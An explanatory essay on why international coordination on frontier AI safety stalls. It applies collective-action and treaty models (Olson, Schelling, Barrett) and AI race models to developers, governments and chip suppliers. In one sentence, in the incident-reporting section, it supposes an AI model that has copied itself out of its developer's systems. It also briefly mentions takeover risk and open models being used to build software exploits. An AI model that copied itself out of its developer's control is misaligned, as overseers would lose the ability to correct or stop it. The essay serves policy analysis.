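# Why Coordination on Frontier AI Safety and Innovation Stalls When Many Actors Are Involved

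## Who has to coordinate on frontier AI, and on what

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and those about to surpass them. A small number of companies train these systems, people in nearly every country use them, and an accident or attack in one place can do harm in many others. Since 2023, governments and companies have tried to agree on how to manage the risks while keeping the benefits. Their agreements have gained signatories and covered more topics, but they contain few binding obligations. Possible explanations include that too many parties are involved, that they discuss too many subjects at once, and that the wish for innovation conflicts with the wish for security. Each problem needs a different remedy. A smaller forum helps if there are too many parties, but it does little if the two most important members want opposite things.

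The main meetings and decisions so far:

- October 2023: the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.
- November 2023: Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: South Korea and Britain held a second summit, in Seoul, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI.
- September 2024: UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which called for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.
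- February 2025: France hosted the next summit, in Paris.
- August 2025: the UN General Assembly approved terms of reference for the panel and the dialogue, according to the ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).
- February 2026: India hosted a summit, the first of the series in the Global South, as the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) points out.
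- July 2026: the UN convened the first session of the Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to Inter Press Service's *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026).

### The actors

The computing power available to a developer, or compute, is a fair guide to whether it can train a frontier model. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the compute of five American developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide (DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million), so the order at the top is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five together probably used less than half of the world's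 AI compute. The rest runs things like recommendation feeds and smaller models, so a rule based only on chip counts would apply to many firms that build nothing near the frontier.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, so the owners of data centres have to coordinate too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute.

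Chinese developers have less compute but are not far behind. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. US government testers put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 "notable" models, a looser category, from American developers in 2025, 30 from Chinese developers and 5 from South Korean developers. Alibaba came third among organisations, after OpenAI and Google. Adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and a few other Chinese firms to the five American ones gives about a dozen companies whose conduct matters most.

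Few countries host the computing power behind frontier AI. Since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) puts two countries' share of the compute behind the leading systems at roughly 90%. Several more countries are involved in supplying the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* lists Taiwan, the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Britain, Germany and South Korea as dominant suppliers of chipmaking inputs. Of these suppliers, only the United States leads in frontier models, but each could help or hinder a rule about who gets the hardware.

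Everyone else mainly uses AI or lives with its effects. Only seven countries had a model among the top 200 in Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, and the heaviest users, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, were not among them. In late 2025, 64% of people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore used AI, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Many countries are also missing from the talks. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* sampled seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. Such countries have limited leverage. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that linking existing initiatives cannot offset American and Chinese dominance but can help other countries develop shared safety baselines and strengthen their collective position.

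### Four things to coordinate on

Sharing scientific findings is the easiest form of coordination. What one laboratory learns about how models fail is just as useful to the next, and nobody has to stop doing anything to publish it. A panel of scientists can still learn something if some countries send no one, but the companies are harder to do without because they hold much of the evidence. Stanford HAI found that in 2025 developers released 80 of 95 notable models without the training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data went into several of their largest systems.

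Reporting incidents is risky for companies, since disclosing a failure invites lawsuits and attention from regulators. Developers have to take part, along with the hospitals, banks and agencies that use the systems and the governments of the places where the harm appears. The countries where the systems are used matter most for reporting, but most of them are unprepared, as are many others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), which assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Older fields have such arrangements. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites the International Health Regulations, which require states to pass on warning signals within a set time, and the International Atomic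 Energy Agency's standard vocabulary, which spares officials from arguing about terms during an emergency. AI harms are harder to fit into such categories. For example, it is not obvious what to call a model that has copied itself out of its developer's systems and then done nothing further.

Common testing standards require agreement on what to measure, how to measure it and which results count as dangerous. Developers would have to spend time on testing before release and give outsiders access. For a standard to cover the frontier, about a dozen companies and the governments that can inspect them would have to join, though even three or four companies using the same test would produce comparable results. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) distinguishes problems like developing common platforms, where each party's interest mostly matches the group's, from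 competitive races, where it does not. A testing standard starts as the first kind of problem but becomes the second once a bad result can delay a launch, because each developer then has a reason to want a lenient test.

Developers give up the most under limits on development, because they lose revenue and perhaps their lead. These limits include caps on the size of training runs, pauses, and pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can catch up. Every company at or near the frontier has to take part, along with a government able to compel it. If a limit bound only American companies, Chinese ones would reach the same level in about seven months, assuming they kept their pace without new American models to learn from. Chip suppliers could help verify that the parties keep their promises, but chips are already being smuggled into China. Epoch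 AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips had arrived this way by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh do not include limits on development among the five tasks they propose for joint work, which are evaluation, verification, incident response, the governance of agents and open models, and capacity building.

More burdensome forms of coordination do not necessarily need more countries. Incident reporting needs the most countries, but it can still work if some do not take part. A limit on development might need only two governments and a few suppliers, but it could fail if any one of them refused.

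### Why actors hold back

A lower risk of global catastrophe is a public good because it benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* why markets supply too little of such goods. A company that spends on safety bears the whole cost but captures only part of the benefit, and its rivals can free ride by benefiting from its effort without contributing.

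Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to make a safety effort. Each effort places a burden of 3 on the developer who makes it and gives both developers a benefit of 2 each.

| | B contributes | B does not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A does not contribute** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B contributes, A gets 1 by contributing (2 + 2 − 3) and 2 by not contributing. If B does not contribute, A loses 1 by contributing and nothing by not contributing. A therefore does better by not contributing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so neither contributes and both get 0, when both could have had 1. This is a collective action problem, which arises whenever a contribution takes more from the contributor than it gives back to them, but less than it gives to everyone combined.

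If A's own benefit from its effort were 4 instead of 2, A would contribute alone and B would free ride. The economist Mancur Olson called a group like this "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to AI, suggesting that great powers might supply some safety out of self-interest, but they add that great powers acting separately may also feed a race. Mengesha expects companies to resist costly measures unless they see them as fair and as binding on their competitors too. That is an argument for a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every developer at once.

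Blomquist and colleagues concede two weaknesses in treating AI safety as a public good. The inputs to safety work (compute, money, skilled people) are scarce and easy to withhold, and talk of a collective duty could obscure the responsibility of the few developers and states with real control.

Three more terms describe the agreements themselves. Participation is the number and kind of countries or companies that join. Agenda breadth is the number of distinct subjects that one negotiation or declaration covers. The UN discussion summarised in *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) was broad, covering labour markets, national security, human rights, education and leisure. Natorski (2025) observes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments habitually set opportunities beside risks in their joint texts, as they did at Bletchley Park, so breadth is partly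 built in. Depth is how much an agreement requires its members to do that they would not have done anyway. A promise to cap the training of frontier models would have a great deal of depth if the United States made it, but almost none if Norway did, since no Norwegian company is near the frontier.

### Three meanings of "security"

People in this debate use one word for aims that can pull apart.

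Some people use "safety" to mean preventing AI systems from causing unintended damage or escaping their operators' control. Safety in this sense conflicts with innovation mainly by delaying releases. Testing takes weeks or months, an unfavourable result can keep a product off the market, and a competitor gets the gains from being first.

Others mean protection against misuse and theft. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI reports that its researchers used GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. A developer can refuse a suspicious customer of its online service but cannot recall a model once it has been downloaded. Keeping a model closed lowers that risk, but it also shuts out the start-ups, universities and poorer countries that build on open models. The protection is temporary,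 because the best open models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by only six or seven months.

The last meaning of security is national advantage over rivals. In 2025 the US government issued an order to strengthen American dominance in AI and remove regulatory barriers, according to Stanford HAI. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues for restricting chip exports to China to maximise the American lead in compute. Security in this sense tends to favour innovation at home, often at the expense of safety rules, and to obstruct it abroad. Obstructing it abroad also means that domestic chipmakers lose sales and scientists lose foreign partners.

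Some techniques that make a model safer also make it more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues stress. An official worried about accidents would publish such a technique, but one worried about China would consider that reckless and classify it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led their report from Beijing and Cambridge, exclude military uses from it. That makes a shared text easier to write but leaves much of the rivalry between governments unaddressed.

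### How to recognise a stall

Talks have stalled when they continue, and the parties go on signing texts, but the obligations do not become more specific, verified or enforced. Four signs are visible from outside:

- The texts contain no obligations that a party could be caught breaking: no named actor, no date, no threshold.
- Deadlines pass without the promised result, and nobody answers for it.
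- Parties whose participation the object requires stay away or decline to sign.
- Nobody has the task, the access or the means to check whether the parties keep their word.

A single sign of stalling proves little because new forums usually begin with a vague declaration, so the test needs at least two rounds of the same talks. The test also depends on what is being coordinated. An exchange of scientific findings can succeed without obligations and with many countries absent, but a limit on development that does not include China or has no verification has failed in an essential respect.

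Legal form is a poor guide to the depth of a commitment. Mengesha warns of "cheap talk", commitments that are easy to announce and unlikely to be honoured, but thinks transparency might improve coordination a good deal even without legal commitment. A voluntary promise that outsiders can check may therefore have more depth than a treaty whose signatories nobody inspects.

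## Theory: how group size and a wide agenda affect agreement

In the example with two developers, each got back 2 of the 3 it put in. A contributor's share of the benefit usually shrinks as a group grows. Olson (1965) built a general argument on this in *The Logic of Collective Action* and concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests".

### Why larger groups tend to do worse

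Olson gave three reasons why larger groups find it harder to provide a shared good. Each member gets a smaller fraction of the total benefit, so has less to gain by contributing. It also takes more members to form a subgroup that would gain from providing the good on its own. And organising is harder, because more members have to find one another, bargain over who contributes what and maintain some kind of organisation before they get any benefit.

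Suppose a testing facility costs 20 and is worth 100 to a group whose members benefit equally. With four members, each gets 25, so any one of them would pay for the facility alone. With ten members, each gets 10, so at least three must split the cost to come out ahead. With 100 members, each gets 1, so at least 21 must split it.

This arithmetic assumes that a fixed benefit of 100 is divided among a growing number of members. A lower risk of catastrophe is not divided this way. If the facility is worth 10 to each country whether the group has ten members or 100, three countries can still pay for it and come out ahead.

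In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) used the letter k for the smallest number of contributors who would gain even if everyone else did nothing. He compared a lighthouse for whalers with an agreement among them to catch fewer whales. For the lighthouse, k depends on what the light costs and what it is worth to each whaler, and those who use it without paying do no harm to the others. Under the agreement, outsiders can catch the whales that members leave, so if there are enough outsiders, no number of whalers will gain by holding back.

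Schelling also describes a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it, where the members of a scheme agree to sail only a third of the time. With 100 shipowners, 90 members are enough, because 30 of their vessels and the 10 outsiders' vessels make 40. With 120 shipowners, all of them have to join.

Published safety research resembles the lighthouse, but a cap on training runs is more like the whaling agreement, because a developer outside the cap can take the customers and the lead that members give up. Olson noticed the same problem when firms agree to restrict their output. A single firm outside the agreement can expand until the others gain nothing from their restraint. Such agreements therefore often need every firm to join, which lets a holdout demand most of the gain.

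Olson thought that differences among a group's members mattered as well as their number. A group is more likely to be "privileged", with one member willing to provide the good alone, if its members differ greatly in size or interest. He called the free riding that follows the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might explain why large countries bear so much of the burden in NATO and the United Nations.

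Olson could not predict what happens in groups of intermediate size, where no member would provide the good alone but everyone notices when someone stops contributing. A member of such a group may keep contributing for fear that the others will stop too, or may not. The dozen or so companies at or near the frontier are roughly this kind of group, as are the governments that could regulate them. Whether members notice depends on information as well as group size, since a group can publicise who has contributed.

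Some scholars of international relations argued that cooperation needs a single dominant state to pay for it and decays when that state declines. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, objected that this assumes the other states cannot act together. In Snidal's simple models, the dominant state's decline can leave the group as a whole better off, with the benefits better distributed. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, thought critics of the theory had overstated their case. On AI, a group of middle-sized states could probably pay for shared research or an incident database without American leadership, but they could not limit what American companies develop.

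Larger groups can sometimes do better. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled groups that lobby against one another for a prize. If the burden of effort rises steeply enough as a person does more, the larger group is more effective, even when its members have to divide the prize, because each member can do a little. For example, if the burden rises with the square of effort, ten units of effort place a burden of 100 on one person, but a total of only 10 on ten people who do one unit each. This could apply to work that many countries can share, such as translating tests or collecting incident reports. It is less relevant to training runs, which only a few companies can afford.

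### The effect of numbers depends on the good

In the cases discussed so far, contributions have mostly added up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally assumed this, although some goods work differently. The strength of a chain depends on its weakest link, so only the smallest contribution counts. In a search for a single large prize, only the best attempt counts. Hirshleifer found that free riding does less damage in the weakest-link case than when contributions add up, and more damage in the best-shot case. A party that shirks in the weakest-link case weakens the chain it depends on, whereas when one success is enough for everyone, each party would rather wait for someone else to achieve it.

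*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, examines how the number of parties affects a computer system whose reliability depends on the efforts of programmers and system administrators. When their contributions add up and their costs differ, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. A larger group therefore tends to do better, because it is more likely to include a party with low costs. In the weakest-link case, where reliability depends on whoever does the least, a larger group does worse. It is more likely to include a party with very high costs, and nobody gains by doing more than that party.

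If the parties are identical, however, adding more of them to a weakest-link good does no harm. Each matches the others' effort, and the best level of effort they can reach by matching is also best for the group. Larger groups do worse in Varian's weakest-link model only because they bring in parties with different costs. Ten similar countries could find it easier to agree on a safety standard than three very different ones.

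The parties may still get stuck at a low level. If everyone expects the others to do little, it is sensible to do little too. The same is true of any higher level, up to the most that the least willing party would accept. In *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) studied a related problem, in which each party's risk depends on what the others spend on protection. They give conditions under which a small coalition can tip everyone from a bad outcome to a good one, and describe the smallest coalition that can do it. Where this is possible, a few early movers might bring in the rest without a treaty.

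In *Why cooperate?*, Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, sorts global public goods along similar lines. He distinguishes goods that one state or a few can supply, goods that depend on the states that contribute least, and goods that depend on the combined efforts of all states. He adds mutual restraint, where states agree on what not to do, and common standards. The four objects of coordination on frontier AI fit these categories roughly as follows.

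| Object | Closest type | Effect of adding parties |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific findings | Best single effort for any one discovery, total effort for the field | Helps, or makes no difference |
| Incident reports | Total effort | Helps, because each report adds information |
| Testing standards | Common standard, but weakest link once a bad result can delay a launch | Helps until a reluctant developer pulls the standard down |
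| Limits on development | Mutual restraint, where the loosest limit counts most | Essential for those near the frontier, of little use for others |

The fit is imperfect. Incident reporting becomes a weakest-link problem if the one hospital that doesn't report has seen the failure that mattered. Even so, simply counting countries doesn't make sense for any of the four.

### Why a treaty may stop at four members

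Even where every country could contribute usefully, most may prefer to stay out. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asked how many countries would join a treaty that no outside authority can enforce. Suppose each contribution costs the contributing country 3.5 and gives every country 1, including the contributor. A country that contributed alone would lose 2.5, so none would do so. If ten countries all contributed, each would gain 6.5 (10 − 3.5).

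In Barrett's model, each country first decides whether to join the agreement. The members then decide together whether to contribute, choosing whatever is best for them as a group, and each outsider decides separately. Outsiders never contribute, because a country gains only 1 from its own contribution and gives up 3.5 to make it. If all k members contribute, each gets k − 3.5, which is more than zero only if there are at least four members.

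| Members | Each member's gain if all members contribute | Each outsider's gain if they do | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | The members do not contribute, and everyone gets 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | Nobody wants to join or leave |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | A member does better by leaving |

When there are four members, none of them gains by leaving. If one left, hoping to save its own 3.5 and still benefit from the other three contributions, the remaining members would lose 0.5 each by carrying on. They would therefore stop, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.5. A fifth country would stay out, because it gets 4 without contributing and would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 as a member. If there were only three members, a fourth would join, because its entry would make the treaty worth carrying out and raise its own gain from 0 to 0.5.

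The four members meet the usual tests for a stable agreement, as listed in VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*: no member wants to leave, no outsider wants to join, and members do better than they would without any cooperation. Four is also Schelling's k, the size of the smallest group that gains by cooperating even if no one else does. Barrett adds that the group stops growing once it reaches that size.

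This reasoning does not depend on the total number of countries, so the treaty has four members whether there are 10 countries or 100. But with more countries, it achieves a smaller share of the potential gain. With 10 countries, the members gain 2 between them and the six outsiders gain 24, a total of 26 out of a possible 65, or 40%. With 100 countries, the total is 386 out of a possible 9,650, or 4%.

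In Barrett's model, wide participation is possible when countries gain little from cooperating. If each contribution cost 9.5 instead of 3.5, all ten countries would join, but each would gain only 0.5. When a contribution costs little compared with its total benefit to all countries, a few members are enough to make the treaty worthwhile, and the rest can safely stay outside.

The usual reply is that countries interact repeatedly, so they can punish free riders later. If everyone threatens to stop contributing forever after a single defection, and countries are patient enough, any number of them can cooperate. Barrett objects that a large group would not carry out the threat. Suppose 100 countries are contributing and one stops. The other 99 still get 95.5 each if they continue, but would get nothing if they all stopped. They would therefore keep contributing, and the defector knows this.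 In a group of four, the threat is credible because the remaining three would be better off stopping.

The model assumes that countries are identical, contribute fully or not at all, and can form only one treaty. Allowing a second treaty would change the result in this example. If four of ten countries have a treaty, four of the other six could form a second one on the same terms. Each of the eight members would then get 8 − 3.5 = 4.5, up from 0.5 for the original members and 4 for the new ones, and the two remaining outsiders would get 8. Schelling discusses such successive coalitions and notes that the first can be so large that outsiders have no reason to form their own.

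Governments also have motives that the standard model ignores. *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) models politicians who want future governments to behave responsibly but are tempted to spend while in office. Such politicians may sign a treaty to bind their successors, so more countries join than in the standard model. The effect is stronger where politics is unstable and polarised. It is also stronger where less of the benefit crosses borders, so it is doubtful that it would help much with a global catastrophe risk.

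The most practical way around the problem is to tie the agreement to a benefit that members can withhold from outsiders. Barrett credits the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members for deterring countries from free riding on the protection of the ozone layer. Advanced chips or access to the best models could serve the same purpose for AI, since their owners can withhold them. A treaty that offered only a lower risk of catastrophe could not deter free riding this way, because outsiders would benefit from the lower risk anyway.

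### What a wide agenda adds and what it costs

Tying a treaty to trade is one kind of issue linkage, the practice of negotiating separate subjects as a package. Another kind compensates each side for its concessions on one issue with gains on another. The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett made the case for this kind in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979). Two agreements may each be worthwhile overall but leave one party worse off, and governments are often reluctant to compensate the loser in cash. If the losses fall on different parties, a package can leave everyone better off. James Sebenius, a scholar of negotiation, showed in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that adding an issue can create room for agreement or destroy it.

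Imagine a state with frontier developers and a state without any. The numbers are invented, but the positions are familiar from AI diplomacy.

| Subject | Frontier state | Other state |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | +3 | −1 |
| Shared access to computing power | −1 | +3 |
| **Both together** | **+2** | **+2** |
| Limits on military AI | −3 | +1 |
| **All three together** | **−1** | **+3** |

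Neither of the first two subjects would pass alone, because one of the two states would refuse it. Together they leave both states better off, but if military AI is added, the frontier state refuses the whole package. Adding a subject to the agenda therefore helps when it compensates a party that would otherwise refuse, and does harm when it gives a party that would have agreed a reason to refuse.

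Even a package that benefits everyone takes time to agree on. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of their book on constitutions, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) explain that each party tries to get the largest share of the gain and hides how little it would accept. Olson notes that under a unanimity rule, each party also knows that nothing can happen without its consent. Each subject added to the agenda gives the parties something more to bargain over and another chance to hold out.

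Opportunities for refusal can build up quickly as parties and clauses are added. Suppose a text needs unanimous consent from n parties, and each party independently accepts each contested clause with probability 0.99. A single clause then passes with probability 0.99^n. With ten clauses, there are ten times as many chances for someone to refuse.

| | 28 parties | 88 parties |
|---|---|---|
| One clause passes | 75% | 41% |
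| All ten clauses pass | 6% | about 0.01% |

The chance of agreement here falls as the number of parties multiplied by the number of clauses rises. Ten clauses among 28 parties give 280 chances to refuse, the same as one clause among 280 parties, so halving the number of parties helps as much as halving the number of clauses.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Governments consult their allies and often take positions as a bloc, and a delegation that dislikes one clause is more likely to dislike a related one. If the 88 parties decided as ten blocs, each with the same 1% chance of refusing a clause, there would be a 37% chance that all ten clauses pass. Linkage also breaks independence, because a government may accept a clause it dislikes to get another it wants. But a party may also reject a clause it would otherwise accept, in the hope of winning a concession.

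The 1% can also change, because negotiators who expect a refusal rewrite the clause until nobody objects, usually by replacing a duty with an aspiration or removing a date. If that cuts the chance of refusal from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that 88 parties accept all ten clauses rises from about 0.01% to 41%. Large talks with a wide agenda are therefore more likely to end in a weak text than in no text, because the parties can always agree on something if they ask little enough of one another.

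### Participation and depth

There may be a trade-off between participation in an agreement and its depth, or how much cooperation it requires. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that an agreement will be deeper if it begins with the states that want the most cooperation and admits others later, as they become willing to accept the existing terms. If every state joins at the start, the reluctant ones help set the terms and keep them weak.

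Suppose five countries are willing to take on burdens of up to 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. If all members must accept the same obligation and any of them can refuse, all five can agree on only 2 each, a total of 10. The three most willing countries could agree on 6 each, a total of 18, so the smaller agreement achieves more even though two countries do nothing.

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan, another political scientist, objected that the trade-off comes from requiring every member to do the same. If each of the five countries does as much as it is willing to do, the total is 30, and admitting the most reluctant country does not lower anyone else's obligation. A large agreement can therefore also be deep if its members accept unequal duties.

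Gilligan's objection is convincing for goods where contributions add up. Countries with frontier developers could promise to test models while the rest promised to report incidents, and each promise would be useful by itself. The objection is much weaker for a limit on development, because a strict limit on one developer achieves little if a rival has a loose one. The trade-off is therefore likely to remain where a common rule is needed, and the way to reduce it is to leave out countries whose developers are far from the frontier.

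Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had argued two years earlier that states mostly keep their treaty promises because they promise little beyond what they would have done anyway. Other scholars had taken the high rate of compliance as a sign that treaties need no sanctions. Barrett assumed that every member always complies and found that this did not change the number of members in his basic model. He thought getting countries to join was harder than getting them to comply, because a threat strong enough to stop a member from leaving is also strong enough to stop it from cheating. For AI, this holds only if the other parties can detect the cheating, and a secret training run is harder to detect than a withdrawal.

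In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal conjecture that states restrict membership when members have strong reasons to cheat, or when it is unclear who is committed. They expect wider membership when states mainly disagree about who gets what, because more parties allow more trades. They expect scope to widen in these disputes too, because more issues also allow more trades. Scope should also widen when there are many different parties or when cheating is tempting, since linked issues provide rewards and penalties.

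Applied to AI, these conjectures favour a small group for limits on development, with other subjects such as chip exports added so that cheaters have more to lose. They favour a larger group for disputes about access to computing power. They also make it harder to blame a stall on a broad agenda alone. If states widen the agenda because the parties are many and want different things, negotiations with long agendas will also tend to have many participants, and their failures will not show whether the agenda or the number of participants was responsible.

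## Models of AI companies racing under a shared risk

In Barrett's treaty model, a contribution costs a country the same amount whatever the others do. For an AI company, the main burden of slowing down is that a rival may get ahead, so the burden depends on how fast its rivals move. Several economists and philosophers have built formal models in which companies compete for a prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. They use these models to find an equilibrium, a set of choices that no company would want to change as long as the others kept to theirs.

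### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster. Once a team has won, the losers' safety levels don't affect the probability of disaster, because only the first AI counts.

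A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity", and a disaster at 0. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Every team can improve its odds by cutting safety a little. If μ is large, the teams differ widely in capability and a small cut rarely changes who wins. If μ is small, recklessness largely decides the race. The danger also depends on what the teams know. With an enmity of 1, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

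| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of five teams wins only a fifth of the time, so it seldom suffers from its own low safety level, but cutting safety improves its chances as much as it would against one rival. When all capabilities are public, the two best of five teams are likely to be close together, which pushes the leader to cut safety. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

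Information about rivals can raise the danger because the leader learns how close the second team is. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader can keep its safety level no higher than 0.1, because at any higher level the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. Information can also lower the danger. With two teams and both μ and enmity at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

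The teams in this model each choose once, all at the same time. None can slow down, watch the others and respond, so the result only weakly supports keeping progress secret in a race that lasts for years.

### How three companies divide their computing power

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster companies would develop AI when competing than under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

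Each company's computing power doubles every six months, and the company divides it among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, the company chooses the capability share, and customers get the rest. With 50% going to capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Halving that share to 25% lengthens the period only to about 22 months, partly because research has diminishing returns (four times the computing power doubles the pace) and partly because a slower company has more computing power by the time it reaches each level.

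Delay gives the company time to learn more about safety before it reaches each level of capability, and a year of such learning cuts the danger at every later level by nearly two-thirds. But the company also spends longer at each level, exposed to the danger of the models it already has. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of learning outweighs the added exposure, so delay makes a catastrophe less likely.

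A catastrophe at any one company wipes out the future value of all three. When a company speeds up, it raises the risk equally for all of them, but it counts only its own loss, which is a third of the total.

If there is no catastrophe, every company keeps a certain amount of value, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth three times that amount. A company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

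Suppose one of the three companies is considering another month of delay. Let V be the amount by which the hazard would fall if all three delayed by a month. (Hazard is added up over the whole period and is close to the probability of a catastrophe when the risk is small.) If one company delays alone, the hazard falls by V/3. The company loses 0.25% of its expected value because the payoff comes later, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning get worse. It therefore delays only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means V must be at least 8.25%.

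Under a common rule, all three delay together. The hazard falls by the full V, nobody's odds change, and the only loss is the 0.25%. The companies would jointly accept any delay for which V is at least 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower. For N companies, the threshold for one company acting alone is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds, and π is the prize as a share of everything the companies stand to gain. Under a common rule it is simply V ≥ r.

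### What a common rule would change

| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same, but a lead counts half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Same, but a lead counts for nothing | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
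| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ at the value that makes racing companies choose a 50% share. The other rows follow from those inputs. The 69 months therefore comes from one scenario, in which the companies almost stop capability research for years and no foreign developer takes advantage. A delay of at most a year is closer to what governments might agree to, but it would still leave the probability of catastrophe at 47%.

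Gan attributes 65% of the difference between racing and a common rule to the prize for leading. This is the average of two estimates that remove the causes of racing in different orders. If a lead counts for nothing, the probability falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap. If companies first take full account of the risk they create, the probability falls to 33%, and the prize accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The estimates differ because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the harm weighs every private gain from speed three times as heavily against that harm as it would if it counted all of it.

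The prize matters less when the danger is smaller. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the figure one forecasting group gave for an AI takeover by 2100. A common rule then lowers the probability to 3.8%, and a racing company's threshold for delay is about 7 times that of a common rule, down from 33 times. The prize explains 44% of the gap on average, so most of the gap comes from the risk that companies ignore.

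If the risk from a full-speed takeoff is below about 12%, the model no longer fits its starting point, because companies would put more than half of their computing power into capability research even with no prize for arriving early. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10%. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably raise them. But someone who accepted them even at full speed would not need a prize to explain why companies race.

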